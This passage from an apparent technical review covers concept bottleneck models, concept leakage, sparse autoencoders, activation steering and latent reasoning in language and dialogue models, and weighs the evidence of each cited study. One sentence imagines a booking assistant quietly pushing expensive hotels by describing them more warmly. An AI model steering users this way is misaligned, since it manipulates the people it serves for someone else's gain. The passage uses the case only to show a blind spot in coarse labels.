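A strict bottleneck of dialogue acts would not work for a chatbot, because "inform, address" does not specify which address to give. DiactTOD's decoder receives both the act and the conversation. Koh and colleagues warn that such a side channel prevents clean corrections, because the model can recover the original concept from the other input. Hudeček and Dušek's attention mechanism caused the same problem.

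Even a strict bottleneck can grade X-rays slightly worse when its predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. This happened with a joint model that had a very low λ.

### A named unit can carry other information

The likely cause is concept leakage, in which a unit trained to represent one concept also carries other information. Suppose a unit in the travel-booking system outputs the probability that a reply is a request:

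| Reply | True label | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant request | 1 | 0.90 |
| Hotel request | 1 | 0.99 |
| Restaurant information | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hotel information | 0 | 0.10 |

The output is always correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But the four values are all different, so the next network can also use them to determine the topic. If that network has to predict the topic, the leak can reduce the total loss, because it adds only about 0.06 to the average concept loss and can remove up to 0.69 (ln 2) from the loss on the final answer.

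Suppose a person sees 0.90 for a restaurant request and changes it to 1, intending only to make the model certain. Because 1 is closer to the value for hotel requests, the next network may switch the topic to hotels.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence of leakage in the knee X-ray task. They trained joint bottlenecks with one concept each and compared them with models given that concept's true value. The models given the true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The single-concept bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint bottleneck with all ten concepts. Their units therefore very likely carried information beyond the concepts they were labelled with.

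When the two networks were trained separately, the single-concept errors were 0.58 to 0.79, similar to those with the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that separate training may be the only version that works as intended. Even then, maps of which pixels affected each unit showed the "wing pattern" unit responding to the whole bird, though the researchers caution that the mapping methods may be partly responsible for this result.

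Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the two concept probabilities. Both concept labels were "no" for every digit, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

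The probabilities contain more information than the labels because they depend on how closely each digit resembles a four or a five, which differs between digits. The second network could use this information because it trained on the first network's outputs. In Margeloiu and colleagues' separately trained version, the second network trained on the true labels, which don't include those differences.

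A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. True labels for two numbers allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the answer is a coin toss when only one of the two is positive. The joint bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third number.

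Adding a spare unit for the missing number didn't reliably help. Sometimes it carried information about the two labelled numbers instead. Removing correlations between the units also failed, as we would expect from the XOR code.

### Measuring leakage, and deciding whether to remove it

Accuracy can't reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that predicted both the concepts and the final answer perfectly on pictures of 3D shapes. They replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which should have changed nothing. One model kept its accuracy, but the other, which had been trained with a tenth as much weight on concept labels, lost 67 percentage points.

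Their leakage score for a concept is

[ I(unit; answer) − I(label; answer) ] / H(answer)

or 0 if that is negative. I is mutual information and H is entropy, as before. In the travel-booking example with topic as the answer, the label reveals nothing about the topic and the unit reveals everything, so the score is 1, the maximum. Across eight data sets, higher average scores went with larger losses of accuracy after correction, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory and test it mainly on synthetic data.

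Increasing the weight on concept labels reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage never reached zero in models whose units output probabilities or similar scores, and that very high weights interfered with learning the task. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes the channel shown in the table above. A large set of rounded concepts may still carry more information than expected, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, captured a good deal of information about the images. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty for any information in a unit that isn't needed to represent its concept.

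*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing leakage because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. On the bird photographs, with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%.

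The extra units would normally make the model ignore corrections, so Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that rewards the right answer after every concept has been set to its true value. The model then responded well to corrections and relied on nearly the same concepts as the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five most influential inputs for each species, compared with 2.01 without the term.

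This is good evidence that leakage needn't ruin control, but weaker evidence about whether people can understand the model, because the extra 26 points of accuracy come from units that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the named concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. But that model's predictions, including the wrong ones, follow from its named concepts, so a reader can check each step. A designer has to choose between a model with leakage and one without, and a chatbot that must mention restaurant names and opening times will almost certainly need some unnamed information.

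Some language models also use concept bottlenecks. According to the overview in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), Text Bottleneck Models (2024) classify documents through concepts written in ordinary language, which a language model often proposes or refines. Concept Bottleneck LLMs (2025) use concepts for classification or for controlling a larger model. *Gated Concept Adapters* learns its concept dimensions inside the network, so no one has to write a list of concepts first, but someone then has to find out what the learned dimensions mean.

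When a language model also labels the concepts, its mistakes become part of the training data. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how reliable each label is and take that into account during training. This helps with labels that are probably wrong, but not with concepts missing from the list, because they have no labels to assess.

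### Similarity judgements instead of names

People can also give a model knowledge without labelling anything. They can pick the odd one out of three examples, and the model can learn to place the other two closer together. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) applies human similarity judgements to image models. This approach is attractive for dialogue because people can often tell that two replies do the same sort of thing before anyone has invented a label for it.

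However, similarity judgements alone can't give each latent variable a meaning, because they constrain only distances. In the travel-booking example with continuous variables, a restaurant request at (−1, −1) and a hotel request at (−1, 1) are 2 units apart. After the 45-degree rotation, they lie at (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), still 2 units apart. A model could match every human similarity judgement and still mix act and topic in both variables.

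The researcher also has to specify in the question what kind of similarity matters. Suppose people must pick the odd one out from a restaurant request, a hotel request and some hotel information. A person thinking about dialogue acts would pick the information, while a person thinking about topics would pick the restaurant request. Asking which reply does something different would direct everyone to the act, but the researcher would then, in effect, have chosen a factor to label.

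### Disagreement and missing categories

Most of these experiments treat the labels as correct, but real labels can be wrong. The attribute labels for the bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. This makes the labels consistent but removes any real differences between crows. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their correction results for birds are optimistic, because they assume that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

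Majority voting could do more harm in dialogue, where disagreement often means that an utterance has two functions. If two annotators label "11 am please" as "inform" and one labels it as "request", the majority label is just "inform", and a model that represents both functions will appear partly wrong. Such cases may be common, since people often disagreed about the StudyChat labels too. Keeping all three votes as the training target would preserve the ambiguity.

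Annotation schemes can also conflict, as DiactTOD and GALAXY report from combining corpora, so the same feature can match one scheme well and another badly.

A missing category is the hardest fault to notice. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model picks up signs of spread and encodes them in the unit for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also change the information about spread that the model uses.

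A dialogue scheme with only "request", "inform" and "thank" can also miss changes in a system's behaviour. Suppose a booking assistant starts to push expensive hotels by describing them more warmly. Those replies would all be correctly labelled "inform", so the labels would not show the change.

Leakage can help expose such gaps. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if a model's concept probabilities predict the outcome better than the true concept labels do, the list of concepts may be missing something important. They recommend that experts refine the concepts or look for new ones. In one of their toy examples, an expert could split a vague concept into sub-concepts that predicted the outcome much better.

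## Does the same hold inside today's large conversational models?

Most large conversational models have no variable designed for choosing an action. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. If the model is about to ask which part of town the user prefers, its activations probably reflect that, but its designers didn't choose which ones would.

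Researchers therefore have to find features after training. Posterior collapse is less of a concern here, because everything the model computes about the conversation passes through its activations. But a feature that researchers find in the activations may not affect the reply.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has activations, and each feature has its own direction, a pattern spread over many activations. Interpreting the network then requires finding these directions, much as interpreting the rotated travel-booking code would require finding the original axes.

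### Finding directions without labels

The best-known unlabelled method is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector x, computes a strength for each of many thousands of features, and rebuilds x from the few features whose strength is above zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The standard loss, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give it, is

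E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. Many newer versions, called TopK, drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

Like the ELBO, this loss balances reconstruction against a penalty, but here the penalty favours some axes over others. Suppose two perpendicular directions stand for "request" and "hotel", and a sentence has strength 1 on "request" alone. The penalty is 1 if the autoencoder has a feature for that direction. If the features were rotated by 45 degrees, the same sentence would need two features at about 0.71 each, and the penalty would be about 1.41.

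The penalty can also favour the wrong features. If most sentences about hotels in the training data are requests, representing one with separate "hotel" and "request" features, each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions gives a penalty of only 1.41, so training favours a "hotel request" feature over separate ones for the act and the topic. Since every reply has both an act and a topic, a sparse autoencoder trained on dialogue could easily learn such combinations. People could name them, but would need many more names than if acts and topics had separate features.

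Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions, using artificial activations whose true features were known. They built activations of 100 numbers each from a set of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, as it was for VAEs.

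### Descriptions written by language models

Experts could name a few dozen latent actions by hand, but a sparse autoencoder may have 100,000 features. So researchers usually give a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with new passages and ask which ones activate the feature. Language models thus do the work that experts and crowd workers did in Zhao and colleagues' naming test.

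The descriptions can be specific. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), one feature is described as adverbs of frequency, such as "often". This description scored 0.94 out of 1 for predicting which passages activate the feature. The average score across two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each was 0.72.

An accurate description still might not describe anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models of various sizes with others trained on copies of those models with random weights. The description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more on small models.

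A random network with ordinary inputs still preserves information about which words it received, so a feature can respond reliably to one word and be described accurately. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to about chance. The random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

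So in dialogue, a sparse autoencoder trained on a random network could plausibly have a feature for the word "thanks" that anyone would call "thanking". The name would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned to represent thanking as an action.

Korznikov and colleagues took a different approach and kept the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values. On Gemma-2-2B, these versions did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

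| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" covers more than one design. In one, training could change each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A unit-length feature could therefore still learn a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. So these results don't show that learning is useless, but they do show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

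### Do different runs find the same features?

Locatello and colleagues found that two VAEs trained with different random seeds could score very differently on disentanglement. Sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder. They counted a feature as shared if the matched features' encoder vectors and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% when trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B.

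Many of the features found in only one run were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity to its counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. Someone who inspected only the second run wouldn't know such a feature could be found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

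More recent work shows that the disagreement between runs is less serious than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

The stable features, those that kept reappearing, also mattered more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often, but removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

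Taken together, the directions of the unstable features lie in roughly the same region of the activation space in each run, but each run divides that region differently. This resembles the 45-degree rotation, where two codes describe the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 independent features and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. The 80 independent features reappeared in nearly every run, while the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

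Repeated runs can also reveal the problem that description scores don't detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, few features remained stable, though their descriptions could still score well. It therefore makes sense to check that a feature reappears in a second run before relying on it. This check doesn't show whether people can interpret the feature, because it could reappear every time and still match no human concept.

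Older autoencoders with the penalty on feature strengths had almost no unstable features (0.3%, against 9.8% for TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active features), but they explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892).

### Directions found with labels

If people already know which concept they want, they can skip the search and use labelled examples. The simplest method averages the activations for passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average for passages that don't:

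w = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

The dot product of the direction w with a new activation vector h then measures how strongly the concept is present. Steering adds a multiple of w to h while the model generates text, which should make the concept appear in the output.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with sparse autoencoders and several other methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma-2. The concepts came from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, so each had a feature that was supposed to represent it. Each concept had 144 training examples, none labelled by people. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies in the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model being tested wrote the rest, with no instruction about the concept.

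The detection test included passages that used related words in a different sense. Its score is AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. A low score on any one of them sharply lowered the combined score.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
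| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labels to choose a better feature from the same sparse autoencoder raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Locatello and colleagues similarly used a hundred labelled images to choose between trained VAEs. But the features that were better at detection were no better at steering.

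The linear probe shows the same gap between prediction and control more clearly. It detected concepts as well as any method, but its direction was less effective for steering than a sparse autoencoder feature. ReFT-r1 did much better, probably because it was trained for both detection and steering.

The detection results call for caution because word counts did about as well as the best sparse autoencoder features, without using the model's activations. A method could therefore do well on this test by picking up vocabulary, and the test provides little evidence about more abstract features, such as whether a reply is asking or informing.

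Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain the sparse autoencoders' low scores. The published descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss broader concepts. Steering with a wrongly described feature should fail to produce the described concept, even if the feature reliably controls something else.

Prompting is the biggest change from the small dialogue models. A designer could not ask Wen and colleagues' restaurant system for an apology, so a latent action was one of the few ways to control it. A large model has learned to follow instructions, and prompting gave the best steering score of any method here. A readable feature is therefore less necessary for control, though it could still help someone find out what the model does without being asked.

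### Are sparse features useful for prediction?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse features make better inputs for probes than raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

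For each task, the researchers first chose the best of five standard methods on validation data, then chose again with sparse probes added to the options. With plenty of training data, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly.

The researchers expected sparse features to help more when data were poor, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But sparse features did not improve results on average when there were few examples, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, sparse probes often did worse than a standard probe.

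Readable features did help the researchers look for the cause. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", with test sentences in a different language from the training sentences. Of the eight features chosen for the probe, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC by 0.024. The gain was small, but it is the same kind of benefit that Madan and colleagues got from editing readable dialogue states. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could provide many of the insights that had first seemed to require sparse autoencoders.

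### Better labels for the same features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because the autoencoders' features had poor descriptions. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

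On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered the model about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the filter that removed features with little estimated influence on the model's output made only a modest difference. So features that predicted a human tag often controlled the corresponding topic too.

This is good evidence that some sparse features can be named and used for control. It is weaker evidence that they can match fine-tuning in general, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier to work into a reply. The selected features are the best matches from a very large set, so they don't show what a typical feature can do.

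Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

Human labels helped here by identifying useful features and giving them better names. The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with the original machine-written descriptions, so some of the improvement came from the choice of features rather than the new names.

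### Conversational moves in a speech model

Topics like baseball are easier to recognise from individual words than dialogue acts are. Avsian and colleagues worked with the five conversational moves described earlier, which are closer to latent actions than topics are. They used three large speech models and left the weights unchanged.

Their main corpus was MapTask, in which one person describes a route and another, who has a slightly different map, tries to draw it. The researchers used human labels of the moves in these conversations to train the controller that predicts the next move and to find a direction in the activations for each move. The finished system doesn't need labels during a conversation.

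The controller predicted the next move correctly 60% of the time on average across MapTask and two other corpora, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common move. GPT-4o, given a few examples and asked to name the next move, also scored 42%. But a probe given only the model's word vectors, before any processing by later layers, reached 57%, so most of the information needed for the controller's predictions was available from the words themselves.

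The controller might not be able to do much better, because people in the same situation choose different moves. After hearing "do you see what I mean", one person answered "yeah" and another asked whether to go straight up first. In contexts where people's choices varied most, the controller was right 46% of the time, while always picking the most common choice would have been right 49% of the time.

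For control, the researchers told each method which move to make and checked the reply with a language model. That model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73.9% of a sample of 500 replies. Adding the direction for the right move produced it 60.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the best alternative and 34.4% for the baseline. (The paper calls the baseline direct prompting, but its scores are the same as those of the model with no target move. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a simple request for a move would work.)

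The directions came only from MapTask but also worked on the other two corpora, where people searched for objects or were guided through a building. This is a stronger test of whether their meaning is stable than most of the small dialogue models received, and the directions at least partly passed it.

Some moves were much easier to control than others. Adding the "query" direction raised the share of queries from 5% to 96% in one test, while the "reply" direction produced a reply only 14% of the time. Giving the controller information about the previous speaker's move made it more precise at predicting replies but didn't improve the complete system.

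When the controller chose the moves, the complete system matched the human move in 46.9% of cases, about the same as fine-tuning (46.6%). Fine-tuning was better at matching people's wording, but the controller lets a person see which move it has selected and choose another.

Avsian and colleagues also found a direction that needed no annotation. A transcript already shows whether the next turn belongs to the same speaker, which gives a target for when to stop talking, much as speaker identity gave Zhang and colleagues their persona features. Steering along this direction changed the average reply length from 71.3 words at one extreme to 10.4 at the other. The five moves needed human labels, and the study didn't test whether a method that doesn't use labels, such as a sparse autoencoder, would have found them.

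### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Many language models write out readable intermediate steps before they answer. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of this text with hidden vectors, which saves time but brings back the problem of an unreadable intermediate variable. In systems such as CoConut, the model's final activation vector at one position becomes the input at the next, without being turned into a word. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer.

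In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such vectors correspond to written reasoning steps. They trained a linear map from the hidden vectors to the model's activations at the end of each written step. Applying the map raised the vectors' cosine similarity to those activations by 0.61. They also fed the vectors into the layer that normally chooses the next word, and the top word matched the written step 38% of the time.

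These results suggest that the vectors contain information about the reasoning, but the linear map was compared with a weak baseline. A map that ignored its input and always produced the average written step might also have beaten the unchanged vectors. Pairing each hidden vector with a step from a different problem, as a control, would show how much the map depends on the right vector.

The researchers then changed the vectors and recorded how often the final answer changed:

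| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all hidden vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Push an early vector towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Use the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Use the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the early vectors are critical and that the sequence encodes a transferable plan, but the table supports a more modest conclusion. Edits can influence the answer, but the model gave the same answer almost 90% of the time with no hidden vectors. Vectors from a different problem also had little effect on the answer, whereas written reasoning from a different problem nearly always changed it. The model seems to get most of its answers directly from the question. Similarly, in Hudeček and Dušek's system on MultiWOZ, attention let the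 decoder bypass a code that still predicted the right action.

Edits based on this analysis raised accuracy on three sets of maths problems by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. One of the edits pushes a vector in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. This appears to require knowing that answer, so the gains from this edit are weaker evidence that the method would help in practice.

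### Hidden steps that can be turned back into text

A second paper with the same first author, *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to continuous vectors. It describes them as largely opaque and replaces them with 10,000 discrete codes, which work like the values of a categorical latent variable.

The codes come from written reasoning. The method turns the text into an image, compresses the image into a short series of vectors, and replaces each vector with the nearest code. A decoder learns to recover the original text from the codes. The language model then learns to produce the codes itself before answering. Nobody labels what a code means, but the method needs a large collection of written solutions.

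On a set of grade-school maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 62.2% correctly using about six codes per problem. It scored 27.4% with no intermediate steps and 83.1% with written reasoning, which took about 120 tokens. The codes improved accuracy, but much less than written reasoning, which people can read.

The researchers published examples of decoded reasoning to show that the codes are interpretable. In one, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text correctly multiplies 3 by 60 to get 180, then 180 by 3 to get 540, but gives the distances in miles. In another, the decoder changes a worker's name from Eliza to "Ethan" and adds a meaningless phrase about "extra comic pays".

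The decoder doesn't see the question, so the correct numbers are good evidence that the codes contain the calculation. Chang and colleagues consider the mistakes inconsequential because the arithmetic is right. That may be reasonable for these problems, but if a restaurant system's decoded plan had the wrong name, someone could approve or reject the wrong recommendation.

The training also rewards codes whose decoded text leads another language model to the correct answer. Removing this reward lowered a related model's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.6%, so encouraging readable steps may have improved accuracy. But the other model also sees the question, so it could sometimes trigger the reward by solving the problem itself.

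The published tests don't show whether the decoded text describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody asked people to rate a random sample of decoded solutions. The researchers also didn't replace one code with another to check whether the answer changed to match the decoded text. For example, if a new code changed "3 times 60" to "4 times 60" in the text, the final answer should change from 540 to 720.
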